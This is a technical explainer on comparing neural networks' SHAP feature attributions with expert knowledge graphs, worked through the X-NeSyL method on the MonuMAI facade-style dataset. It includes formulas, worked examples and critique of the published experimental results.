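# Knowledge graphs as feature-attribution structures for explaining and constraining neural networks

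## Knowledge graphs, signed contributions and where the two meet

A neural network that classifies images uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each class. Training changes the weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. The network can fit these examples without relying on the evidence a specialist would use. It may recognise Gothic churches by their pointed arches, or by the grey sky behind them. To find out which evidence the network uses, and to change that where necessary, some researchers write the specialist's knowledge down as a knowledge graph, a set of statements that link named things. They then compare whether each feature of an image should raise or lower the score, according to the graph, with a measurement of how much it actually did.

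### Knowledge graphs and triples

In *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues define a knowledge graph as data about the real world in which nodes stand for entities and edges stand for relations between them, though they note that the definition remains contested. The phrase dates back to at least 1972, but its present popularity began in 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. An edge and the two nodes it joins form a triple, the smallest statement such a graph can hold, such as (pointed arch, is typical of, Gothic). General statements, such as "all capitals are cities", do not fit into a single edge and need rules on top of the graph.

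An expert graph is a knowledge graph that specialists write and that then serves as the standard for what should count for or against each class. The running example in this field comes from MonuMAI, a University of Granada project that collects photographs of historical facades. Its graph, which rests on the knowledge of art historians, links fourteen architectural parts to four styles. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, who use the graph to correct a network during training, rewrite it as a table with one row per part and one column per style. A cell holds +1 if the graph links the part to the style and −1 if it does not. Five of the fourteen rows look like this:

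| Part | Hispanic-Muslim | Gothic | Renaissance | Baroque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe arch | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pointed arch | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Triangular pediment | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rounded arch | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Broken pediment | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Of the full table's 56 cells, 17 hold +1 and 39 hold −1, so most of its content comes from missing links. In ordinary use, a missing edge means only that nobody has recorded the fact. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a food festival whose start date a tourist board does not yet know. The table instead treats a missing edge as evidence against the style, so if a historian forgot a link, the part gets the wrong sign. This reading is defensible for MonuMAI, because the graph is small and each part should hardly ever appear on facades of a style to which it has no link. It would be much riskier for a large graph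 that many people assembled piecemeal.

The table also leaves out the strength of each relationship, so it can show that a broken pediment should favour Baroque but not by how much. In *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) point out that the edges of a weighted graph can carry both sign and strength, but here they carry only the sign.

### Feature attribution and signed contributions

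A feature attribution is a number for each input feature that measures the feature's effect on one prediction. A signed contribution is an attribution that is positive when the feature supports the class and negative when it counts against the class. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that measure contributions after training from networks that compute them as an intermediate step of the prediction. Methods that compare a network with an expert graph have mostly measured contributions after training, in particular with the Shapley value. In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides a payoff among the players who earned it together; here the features are the players and the score is the payoff.

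Suppose a network gives the class Baroque a score of 0.6 for a facade with a broken pediment (a gable with a gap at its top or base) and a horseshoe arch. The score would be 0.4 with neither part, 0.8 with only the pediment, and 0.1 with only the arch. How much each part changes the score depends on whether the other is already there, so the calculation averages each part's effect over both orders of adding them.

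| Order | Change due to the broken pediment | Change due to the horseshoe arch |
|---|---|---|
| Pediment first | 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| Arch first | 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| Average | +0.45 | −0.25 |

The two contributions sum to +0.2, which is the change from 0.4 to 0.6. On this image, their signs match the historians' entries in the Baroque column of the expert table, which are +1 for the broken pediment and −1 for the horseshoe arch.

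With p features there are more orders, but the principle stays the same. Write v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present. The contribution of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which precisely the members of S come before i. With two features both shares are one half, which gives back the average in the table.

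*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this calculation into wide use under the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It considers all methods that explain a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature, and requires three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output, a missing feature must receive zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley values have all three properties.

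The uniqueness holds only once v is fixed, and because most networks need a value for every input, fixing v means deciding what "without the arch" means. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out two options. The observational option averages over the values that the left-out features tend to take given the known ones, while the interventional option averages over their values in the data at large, regardless of the known features. The choice can reverse a contribution's sign. For example, a network might count rounded arches slightly against Baroque and broken pediments strongly for it, in a city where the two usually occur together. The rounded arch can then receive a positive contribution under the observational option, because its presence makes a broken pediment likely, but its contribution is negative under the interventional option. Lundberg and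 Lee define SHAP using the observational option, but several of their approximations assume independent features, which amounts to using the interventional one. Whether a contribution's sign agrees with an expert graph can therefore depend on this choice as well as on the network.

A comparison has to handle parts that are absent from the image separately, because the +1 in the table describes what the presence of a part should do. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. A facade with no pointed arch has a below-average value for that feature, so if a network has a positive Gothic weight on pointed arches, the feature's contribution will be negative. This is correct, since the lack of a pointed arch is a reason to doubt that a building is Gothic.

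### Parts instead of pixels

An image classifier's output can be attributed to individual pixels, and the contributions are usually shown as a heat map over the photograph. They are hard to link to a knowledge graph because the pixel at a fixed position may show a column in one photograph and sky in the next, so no historian could write a triple about it. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConEx* that users face the same difficulty, because methods that highlight important pixels struggle to connect them with meaningful concepts. A bright patch over a doorway doesn't show whether the network responded to the lintel, the arch above it or the colour of the stone. The concept "broken pediment", by contrast, means the same thing in every image and is already a node in the graph.

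*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) points out that Shapley values can be calculated for features at any scale, such as whole images instead of pixels or words instead of fragments of words. Larger units also make the calculation manageable because there are fewer of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that an exact calculation covers all 2ᵖ subsets of p features, and that no known shortcut works for every model. Fourteen features give 16,384 subsets, while the 40,000 pixels of a small 200 by 200 photograph give a number more than 12,000 digits long. Researchers often use Kernel SHAP instead, which estimates the values by a weighted regression on a sample of the subsets.

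Computing contributions for parts requires a network that works with parts. A part-based classifier first detects named parts and then predicts the class from them. *Explainable Part-Based Vehicle Classifier with Spatial Awareness* (Caduff, Zahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example for traffic cameras. A detector looks for sixteen vehicle parts, such as a wheel, the front of a bus or a tank-shaped load. A second step turns the detections into a list of features, which a simple classifier uses to choose among nineteen kinds of vehicle. The drawback of separating these steps is that detection errors can carry over into the classification. An earlier version recorded each part only as present or absent and used a decision tree to choose the vehicle, so one false detection almost always led to the wrong choice. The newer version scores how well the position of each part fits each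 kind of vehicle, and tolerates such errors much better.

*DisParQ* (2026) describes a system that discovers parts without labels, rather than taking them from an expert's list. It measures each part's importance by removing the part and checking how far the predicted class's score drops. A prediction can then be read as a short list of recognisable parts with weights. To compare that list with a graph, someone still has to match each part to a node.

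### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation in an expert's vocabulary is easy to believe, whether or not it is accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe what the model did. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

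An explanation can also be useful without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who trust the model's predictions more when content words are highlighted will make better decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with labels that people provide, because such labels record what the model should do. An expert graph is one of these labels. Close agreement between a network's contributions and the graph therefore shows that the explanation is plausible to a historian. It is evidence about the network only to the extent that the contributions are faithful, which needs a separate test. If a network uses the wrong features, a faithful explanation will disagree with the graph, and that disagreement is the most useful part of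 the explanation.

One common test, erasure, involves removing the feature with the largest contribution and checking whether the prediction changes. In the Baroque example, removing the pediment lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.1, and removing the arch raises it to 0.8, as expected from the signs of their contributions. But erasure is only a proxy for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, that the available tests rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and propose asking how faithful it is, and for which inputs.

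In a part-based classifier, contributions computed from the list of detected parts explain the second stage but not the detector. If the detector reports a horseshoe arch because of the tilework around it, the contribution of "horseshoe arch" correctly describes how the second stage used the list, but it wrongly suggests that the evidence in the photograph was the arch itself. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examines a related problem in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information among them. After a few exchanges, the numbers stored at the location of one part also carry information from the rest of the image, so the evidence that an explanation credits to that part may come from elsewhere. The paper calls an explanation "region-faithful" only if the evidence for a region comes from that region alone.

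### Three places where a graph can act

Von Rueden and colleagues use the term "informed machine learning" for methods that add prior knowledge, separate from the data, at an explicit point in the learning process. Some use this knowledge to enlarge the training data, but three other points in the process matter more for a graph in which experts record what should count.

The simplest way to bring a knowledge graph and signed contributions together is to compare them after training. One computes the contributions and counts their disagreements with the graph. Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, class such comparisons as plausibility checks. A check may lead someone to collect new data or discard the network, but it does not change the network's scores.

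A graph can also be used in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The loss normally measures errors on the labelled examples. An attribution penalty adds a term that grows as the contributions depart from the graph, and a multiplier sets the weight of this term. The constraint is soft because training will keep a contribution with the wrong sign if it lowers the error term by more than it raises the penalty. The penalty also applies only to the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee that the contributions will agree with the graph on a new image.

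Finally, engineers can build the graph into the network's connections, with a unit for each entity and a link only where the graph has an edge, as some biologists do with genes. Signals then cannot pass directly between entities that the graph does not link, but unless something fixes the signs, training may still give a negative weight to a link that the expert regards as favourable. Unlike comparison after training, both the loss term and the wiring constrain the network.

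The wiring approach is the oldest. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, translated logical rules into a network with input units for facts, hidden units for intermediate conclusions and output units for final ones. They gave a weight of +4 to each condition that had to hold and −4 to each that had to fail. A rule such as "Baroque if there is a broken pediment and a solomonic column and no horseshoe arch" would become a unit with two positive links, one negative link and a threshold of 6. With both Baroque parts and no arch, the input is 8, two above the threshold, and the unit outputs about 0.88. Adding the arch or removing either Baroque part lowers the input to 4, two below the threshold, and the output to about 0.12.

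Others had translated rules into idealised neurons decades earlier, but Towell and Shavlik also trained the resulting network. They assumed that the rules were only approximately correct, added links with near-zero weights for whatever the rules had missed, and let ordinary training on examples revise the whole network, including the signs of its weights. They also tried penalising weights for moving away from their starting values, mainly to keep the trained network readable. This was a forerunner of the attribution penalty, which acts on a feature's effect on the output instead of on the weights.

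## How an expert graph becomes a training signal

Towell and Shavlik put an expert's rules into a network's weights before training began. X-NeSyL (explainable neural-symbolic learning), developed by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, trains the network first, then measures which features it relies on and uses any conflict with an expert graph to steer further training. Its classifier, EXPLANet, is part-based. Its training procedure, SHAP-Backprop, computes SHAP values for the detected parts and trains the part detector harder where those values contradict the graph. The third component, SHAP GED, is a graph edit distance that measures how far the network's use of the parts differs from the graph.

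The graph is the historians' table of +1 and −1 entries. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also wrote a richer version, in which a facade can have any number of architectural elements but has exactly one style. They tried to classify a facade by predicting its missing link to a style, but this did not work. X-NeSyL keeps only the relation "is typical of", which links a part to a style, and adds an artificial relation, "is not typical of", wherever the historians drew no link. Each of the 56 pairs then has a value, KG(k, j), for style k and part j.

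### From a photograph to fourteen numbers

EXPLANet works in two stages. An object detector first draws boxes around the parts it finds and gives each box a probability for each of the fourteen kinds of part. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tried two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. With Faster R-CNN, they keep only the largest probability in each box, set the other thirteen to zero, and add up the boxes. If p′ₘ is the resulting list of fourteen numbers for box m, and there are M boxes, the description of the whole image is

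v = p′₁ + p′₂ + … + p′_M.

For example, two rounded arches with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 give "rounded arch" a value of 1.35. With RetinaNet, the complete lists of probabilities are added, with none set to zero.

The sum discards the positions of the parts, so an arch over the main door counts the same as one in the bell tower. It also combines the number of parts with the detector's confidence in them, so a value of 0.9 may come from one arch detected with 0.9 confidence or from three at 0.3 each. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues concede that intermediate values are hard to interpret.

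The second stage is a small neural network that turns the fourteen values into a probability for each style. It has eleven hidden units and about two hundred parameters. Kernel SHAP, the sampling method for estimating Shapley values, takes the fourteen values, not the photograph, as its features and estimates how much each one raised or lowered the probability of each style.

### The network's own graph

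To compare these contributions with the historians' graph, X-NeSyL turns them into a SHAP attribution graph for each image. A part counts as detected if its value exceeds 0.05. The algorithm links a detected part to every style for which its contribution is positive. It links an undetected part to every style for which its contribution is negative, because a network that lowers a style's score when a part is missing must be using that part as a sign of the style. It draws no other links.

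Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues print the values for one facade. The detector found rounded arches with a total value of 1.35, which takes at least two boxes, and, with much less confidence, a trefoil arch (one with three lobes, like a clover leaf). Six parts have zero contributions to every style. The other eight are as follows:

| Part | Value | Hispanic-Muslim | Gothic | Renaissance | Baroque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
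| Horseshoe arch | 0 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Pointed arch | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Ogee arch | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Trefoil arch | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Triangular pediment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Rounded arch | 1.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Broken pediment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Solomonic column | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total | | −0.16 | −0.23 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

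These numbers produce six links. Two come from detected parts, linking trefoil arch to Renaissance and rounded arch to Baroque. The other four come from parts the detector did not find: horseshoe arch to Hispanic-Muslim, pointed arch and ogee arch to Gothic, and broken pediment to Baroque.

SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and its base value, so their totals for this facade show that the probability of Renaissance is 0.38 above its base value and the probability of Baroque is unchanged. Absent parts supply 0.34 of the 0.38, which means the gain for Renaissance comes almost entirely from elimination. The only detected part that adds anything is the trefoil arch, which the historians link to Gothic. The rounded arches, which they do link to Renaissance, add nothing.

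The individual values are rough. If the four probabilities always sum to one, any increase in one style's probability must be offset by decreases in the others, so a part's exact contributions to the four styles should sum to zero. Rounding to two decimals can shift that sum by at most 0.02, yet it is −0.07 for the ogee arch and +0.06 for the triangular pediment. The contributions in the whole table sum to −0.01, close to the expected zero, so the errors probably arose when the estimation divided the credit among the parts. An error of a few hundredths would be enough to produce the trefoil arch's 0.04 and therefore its link to Renaissance.

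### Counting the disagreements

The graph edit distance here is the number of links that must be added or removed to turn one graph into another. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues found that comparing directly with the full expert graph worked poorly, because the number of detected parts varies so much from image to image. They therefore cut the expert graph down to the parts that have a link in the attribution graph.

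For this facade, six parts remain. The historians' graph has seven links between these parts and the four styles, the network's graph has six, and five links appear in both. The network's link from trefoil arch to Renaissance contradicts the historians' graph. The network's graph also lacks the links from trefoil arch to Gothic and from rounded arch to Renaissance, both of which appear in the list of triples in *Greybox XAI* (2022), a later method that also uses the historians' graph. Three changes would make the two graphs the same, so the distance is 3.

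Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also describe the procedure as counting the "wrong" edges in the attribution graph. Only one edge here is wrong, so the distance is 1. The scores they report, mostly around one, fit this narrower count more easily but do not confirm that they used it. The choice matters because, if only wrong edges count, a network can improve its score by relying on fewer parts.

Cutting down the expert graph has a similar effect even if the distance counts missing links. Eight of the fourteen parts have no link in this attribution graph, so the comparison leaves out the historians' links to them. Against the full 17-link expert graph, the distance would be 13, from one wrong link and twelve missing ones. If the trefoil arch contributed nothing to any style, it would drop out of the comparison too, and the distance would fall from 3 to 1, even though the network would still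 not use trefoil arches as a sign of Gothic. A classifier that ignored every part would have no links and a perfect score of 0, so SHAP GED means little without the network's accuracy.

The distance also ignores the size of a contribution. The broken pediment's −0.16 and the rounded arch's 0.03 each produce one link to Baroque, and the two links count equally.

### From a wrong sign to a larger loss

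SHAP-Backprop works with the contributions themselves, not with the links of the attribution graph. Write S(i, k, j) for the contribution of part j to style k in image i. The misattribution function is

β = max(0, −KG(k, j) × S(i, k, j)).

If the expert entry and the contribution have the same sign, the minus sign makes their product negative, and β is 0. If the signs differ, β equals the size of the contribution. A contribution to a probability lies between −1 and 1, so β lies between 0 and 1. The function applies only to parts with a value above zero. When discussing plots of SHAP values, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a wider set of contributions that should be corrected, including those of absent parts, which their formula exempts.

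The next step turns β into a loss weight α, a factor that makes some errors count more in training. The linear version is α = 1 + hβ and the exponential version is α = e^(hβ), where h sets the strength. The experiments used h = 1, which gives linear weights from 1 to 2 and exponential weights from 1 to about 2.72. For small misattributions, the two versions give almost the same weight. At β = 0.16, the size of the largest contribution in the facade's table, the weights are 1.16 and 1.17. This makes it hard to see why the two versions gave clearly different SHAP GED scores in the published experiments.

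The loss weight multiplies errors of the detector. Faster R-CNN's loss has one term for proposing regions that may contain an object and another for labelling those regions and placing boxes around them. SHAP-Backprop changes only the second term, which becomes

Σᵢ Σ_b α × ℓ(i, b),

where ℓ(i, b) is the error on box b in image i, in both the label and the position of the box. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tried two ways of assigning α. Per box, each box receives the weight for its own kind of part. Per image, every box receives the largest weight that any part in the image has. Both use only the contributions to the image's true style.

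Suppose this facade were a training image with the label Renaissance. The expert entry for trefoil arch and Renaissance is −1 and the contribution is +0.04, so β is 0.04, the linear weight is 1.04 and the exponential weight is about 1.041. For the rounded arch, the expert entry is +1 and the contribution is zero, so β is 0 and the weight is 1. Weighting per box would increase only the errors on the trefoil arch, whereas under weighting per image the errors on the rounded arches would also be multiplied by 1.04, although their contribution does not contradict the graph.

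With any other label, every weight would stay at 1. If the building were Gothic, for example, the trefoil arch would push the network towards the wrong style, but SHAP-Backprop would not correct this because the arch's contribution to the true style is zero. SHAP-Backprop also does not penalise a contribution of zero where the historians expect a positive one, as they do from rounded arches to Renaissance. So β responds to at most one of the three differences between the graphs that SHAP GED can count for this facade, and to none of the four links that come from absent parts. If SHAP GED falls after SHAP-Backprop, part of that fall may be a side effect of a narrower correction.

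The training procedure and the score can conflict, because β treats a part as detected at any value above 0, while the attribution graph uses a threshold of 0.05. Suppose the detector gives a pointed arch on a Gothic facade a value of 0.03, and the arch's contribution to Gothic is −0.1. In the attribution graph, the arch counts as absent and its absence lowers the Gothic score, which creates a link that agrees with the historians. For β, the arch counts as present and lowers the Gothic score, which is a misattribution of 0.1. The attribution graph's result makes more sense here. A value of 0.03 is probably below the average for the images that SHAP uses as a reference, so a classifier that uses pointed arches as evidence for Gothic should give it a negative contribution.

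The problem extends beyond faint detections. If the reference facades have three rounded arches on average and a Baroque facade has only one, the contribution of "rounded arch" to Baroque may be negative even though each arch raises the classifier's Baroque score. SHAP-Backprop would then penalise a network that agrees with the historians.

### What a loss weight can repair

With SHAP-Backprop, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues train a classifier in every epoch of the detector's training (an epoch is one pass through the training images), instead of waiting until the detector is fully trained. They use this classifier to compute the SHAP values, then train the detector with the resulting loss weights.

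Training follows the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the network's own weights would alter the loss fastest. If θ stands for the detector's weights, an update under SHAP-Backprop follows

Σ α ∇ℓ,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. If the method also took the gradient of the misattribution, the update would follow

Σ (α ∇ℓ + ℓ ∇α).

The additional term, ℓ∇α, would change θ in a direction that directly reduces the misattribution. SHAP-Backprop omits this term because it treats α as a constant once computed, so despite the method's name, no gradient passes back through the SHAP values. Passing one back would also be difficult to implement, because Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues wrote the Faster R-CNN detector in PyTorch and the classifier in TensorFlow, a separate library. They mention penalising the classifier as a possibility but do not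 pursue it. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) does add SHAP-based terms to the loss of the model that makes the predictions.

Weighting the detector's loss can help when a misattribution starts with a faulty detection. Suppose the detector often mistakes the rounded arches of Renaissance facades for trefoil arches. A classifier trained on this output will treat trefoil arches as evidence for Renaissance. On one of these boxes, the detector might give the correct label, "rounded arch", a probability of 0.3. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.20. A loss weight of 1.5 raises it to 1.81, so the error has more influence on training. Once the mistakes stop, trefoil arches disappear from the descriptions of Renaissance facades, and the next classifier is no longer trained on data that links the two. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues had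 this situation in mind, and name recurring misdetections as one source of misattribution.

The trefoil arch may instead be real, and the classifier may have learned a coincidence because the few trefoil arches in the training photographs were on Renaissance buildings. If the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, its loss is 0.05, and a weight of 1.5 raises this to 0.08. The extra loss makes the detector slightly more certain that the arch is a trefoil. That slightly raises the value the classifier receives, which may make the unwanted contribution larger. Improving the detector cannot remove the error, because the error lies in how the classifier uses a correct detection. Removing it requires changing the classifier's training examples or using a penalty whose gradient reaches the classifier.

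One published result could belong to either kind. When Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues plotted SHAP values for their validation images, they found that flat arches contributed to the Renaissance class, although the historians link them only to Hispanic-Muslim buildings. Better detection might solve the problem if the detector had mistaken lintelled doorways for flat arches, but not if the flat arches were real. The plots combine many images and do not separate the two possibilities, but comparing the detected boxes with the annotated ones would.

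The feedback from SHAP-Backprop improves detections, which is meant to help the classifier learn the right associations. The classifier can still learn a wrong association from perfect detections. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of methods that combine neural networks with symbolic knowledge, therefore overstates the effect of the feedback when it says that it ensures that what the model learns is consistent with expert knowledge.

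Even for faulty detections, a loss weight may have less effect than expected. Giving some training examples more weight than others is an old technique called importance weighting. A network that can bring the loss close to zero on every example can do so almost regardless of the weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the predictions. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear relation to the share of images that a network labelled as dogs. For an average test image, 82 percent of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

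Later work supports this result. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained it mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that the effect of weighting faded with training, on artificial data and on photographs.

SHAP-Backprop's loss weights never exceed 2.72, so they are very mild by comparison. However, the effect of weighting fades when a network can fit its training data, and the Faster R-CNN detector may not be able to, because Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues trained only its last two layers on the new images. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation, which discourages large weights inside the network, preserved some of the effect. They studied classifiers and gave each class a fixed weight, while SHAP-Backprop computes new weights in every epoch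 and applies them to a detector. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt SHAP-Backprop's weighting, but it does not refute it. If the result carries over, the loss weights matter most in the early epochs, when the classifier that supplies the SHAP values is learning from the detector's least reliable output.

### From "not typical of" to "counts against"

The method also depends on the signs in the expert table. Deriving the 39 entries of −1 from the historians' graph requires inferring "not typical of" from a missing link, and then "counts against" from "not typical of".

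The first inference treats a missing statement as false rather than just unrecorded. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) call this the closed-world assumption and consider it reasonable in limited domains, such as a company's database of its own employees. X-NeSyL makes this assumption for all fourteen parts and four styles.

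A middle course would be to make the closed-world assumption only where it is justified. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes a local closed-world assumption, which treats missing statements as false for selected classes or relations and as unknown elsewhere. It also cites arguments for recording negative statements explicitly. The MonuMAI historians could do this by entering −1 only for pairs they had considered and rejected, and 0 for the rest. The misattribution function would need no change, because β is always 0 when the expert entry is 0.

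Even a complete list of typical parts would not show which parts count against a style. Suppose the four styles are equally common in a collection of photographs, and an ornament appears on 60 percent of Renaissance facades, 25 percent of Baroque ones and 5 percent of each of the other two. A historian might reasonably call it typical of Renaissance alone. But seeing the ornament raises the probability that a facade is Baroque from 25 percent to 25/(60 + 25 + 5 + 5), or about 26 percent, so it is weak evidence for Baroque. A network that learned these frequencies correctly could give the ornament a small positive contribution to the Baroque score, which SHAP-Backprop would treat as an error.

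Whether the ornament counts for or against Baroque also depends on which other styles are in the collection. Suppose the collection gains a fifth style, just as common as the others, in which every facade has the ornament. The probability of Baroque is then 20 percent before anyone sees the ornament and 25/195, about 13 percent, afterwards. The ornament now counts against Baroque, although Baroque facades have not changed and the historian has no reason to alter the link.

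The name of the relation also affects what a missing link means. The triples in *Greybox XAI* have nearly the same links as the X-NeSyL table, but they use the relation "isPartOf". If we take that name literally and assume the graph is complete, a missing link means that the part never occurs on buildings of that style, so finding the part would rule the style out. "Is typical of" does not support such a strong conclusion. *Greybox XAI* also makes less use of missing links, because a simple, transparent model learns from examples how the presence or absence of each part bears on the style.

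Two features of X-NeSyL make the problem less serious. An entry of −1 penalises only positive contributions, so a network can satisfy it by ignoring the part. Many negative contributions will also arise without any penalty, because the probabilities of the four styles sum to one. If a part raises the probability of one style, the combined probability of the others must fall.

Some classifiers make the same prediction whether a missing link means −1 or 0. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compare EXPLANet with a simple classifier that has no trained second stage. For each style, this classifier adds up the values of the parts that the historians consider typical and ignores the rest, so it treats an expert entry of −1 as 0. If it also subtracted the values of the other parts, each style's score would become twice its old score minus the sum of all the part values. That sum is the same for every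 style, so the style with the highest score would not change.

In SHAP-Backprop the choice does matter, because it determines which contributions incur a penalty. Entering 0 wherever the historians are unsure would let the network learn from the photographs whether a part favours a style. But the graph would then no longer flag misleading coincidences in the photographs, such as a few trefoil arches that all happen to be on Renaissance buildings.

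## Experiments on building facades and object parts

Díaz-Rodríguez et al. evaluated X-NeSyL on two collections of photographs. The main one was a version of MonuMAI with 1,092 facades in four styles and boxes around fourteen kinds of part. They used 60 percent of these photographs for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. The other collection, PASCAL-Part, shows everyday things such as animals and vehicles, also with labelled parts.

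MonuMAI's photographs and parts make it a favourable place to try the method. According to *MonuMAI-Open Data*, a page by DaSCI, the Andalusian research institute that publishes the collection, the photographs were chosen so that the monument is centred and fills most of the frame. In the historians' graph, eleven of the fourteen parts each belong to only one style, so one confident detection can often identify the style. Renaissance and Baroque share the other three: rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes.

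The test set is a fifth of the 1,092 images, so it should contain only 218 or 219. The published MonuMAI accuracies all fit 219. The lowest, 54.79 percent, is 120 out of 219, and no whole number out of 218 gives that figure. The next two tables include the number of facades each classifier got right, calculated from these accuracies.

### EXPLANet against simpler classifiers

Díaz-Rodríguez et al. first trained EXPLANet without SHAP-Backprop and compared it with three baselines. The first, ResNet-101, is a standard network that classifies the whole photograph without detecting parts. The second, MonuNet, is a compact network that MonuMAI's creators designed for phones, so Díaz-Rodríguez et al. concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair. The third is the untrained classifier from the previous section, which only adds up each style's typical parts.

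| Classifier | Detection (mAP) | Accuracy (%) | Correct out of 219 | SHAP GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLANet with RetinaNet | 49.5 | 90.4 | 198 | 0.86 |
| EXPLANet with Faster R-CNN | 42.5 | 86.8 | 190 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-101 | – | 84.9 | 186 | – |
| MonuNet | – | 83.11 | 182 | – |
| Expert graph alone | – | 54.79 | 120 | – |

The detection score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and depends on whether the detector finds the right parts and places its boxes accurately. A lower SHAP GED means closer agreement with the historians.

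EXPLANet classified twelve more facades correctly than ResNet-101 when it used RetinaNet as its detector, but only four more when it used Faster R-CNN, the detector in the SHAP-Backprop experiments. The two versions also combine the detected boxes differently, and Díaz-Rodríguez et al. think this probably explains why the RetinaNet version has a better SHAP GED.

The expert graph alone does better than the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four styles, but it misclassifies 99 facades. EXPLANet's trained second stage, working from the same kind of part list, classifies at least 70 more correctly. The graph doesn't record how strongly each part indicates a style, so the untrained classifier counts every typical part equally. Suppose a Gothic church has one pointed arch, detected with a value of 0.9, and two rounded arches from a later rebuilding, with values of 0.8 each. Gothic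 then scores 0.9, while Renaissance and Baroque score 1.6 each. A trained classifier can learn to give one pointed arch more weight than several rounded ones.

This example also produces a tie between Renaissance and Baroque, as will any facade on which the detector finds only parts that the two styles share. Better detection would not break such ties. Díaz-Rodríguez et al. got the same number of correct answers from the graph with either detector, although RetinaNet's detections were clearly better. The missing strengths therefore seem to limit this baseline more than missed parts do. A network can classify badly even when it relies on all the parts the historians name, in the direction they name.

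### Four versions of SHAP-Backprop

The SHAP-Backprop test compares ordinary training with four versions of the loss weight, each combining the linear or exponential formula with weighting per box or per image. All use Faster R-CNN.

| Training | Detection (mAP) | Accuracy (%) | Correct out of 219 | SHAP GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SHAP-Backprop | 42.5 | 86.8 | 190 | 0.93 |
| Linear, per box | 42.4 | 86.3 | 189 | 0.69 |
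| Exponential, per box | 42.3 | 88.6 | 194 | 1.16 |
| Linear, per image | 41.9 | 87.2 | 191 | 0.55 |
| Exponential, per image | 44.2 | 88.6 | 194 | 1.09 |

The largest gain in accuracy is 1.8 points, or four facades. This is smaller than the standard error of an accuracy measured on a random set of 219 images, which is √(0.868 × 0.132 / 219), or about 2.3 points.

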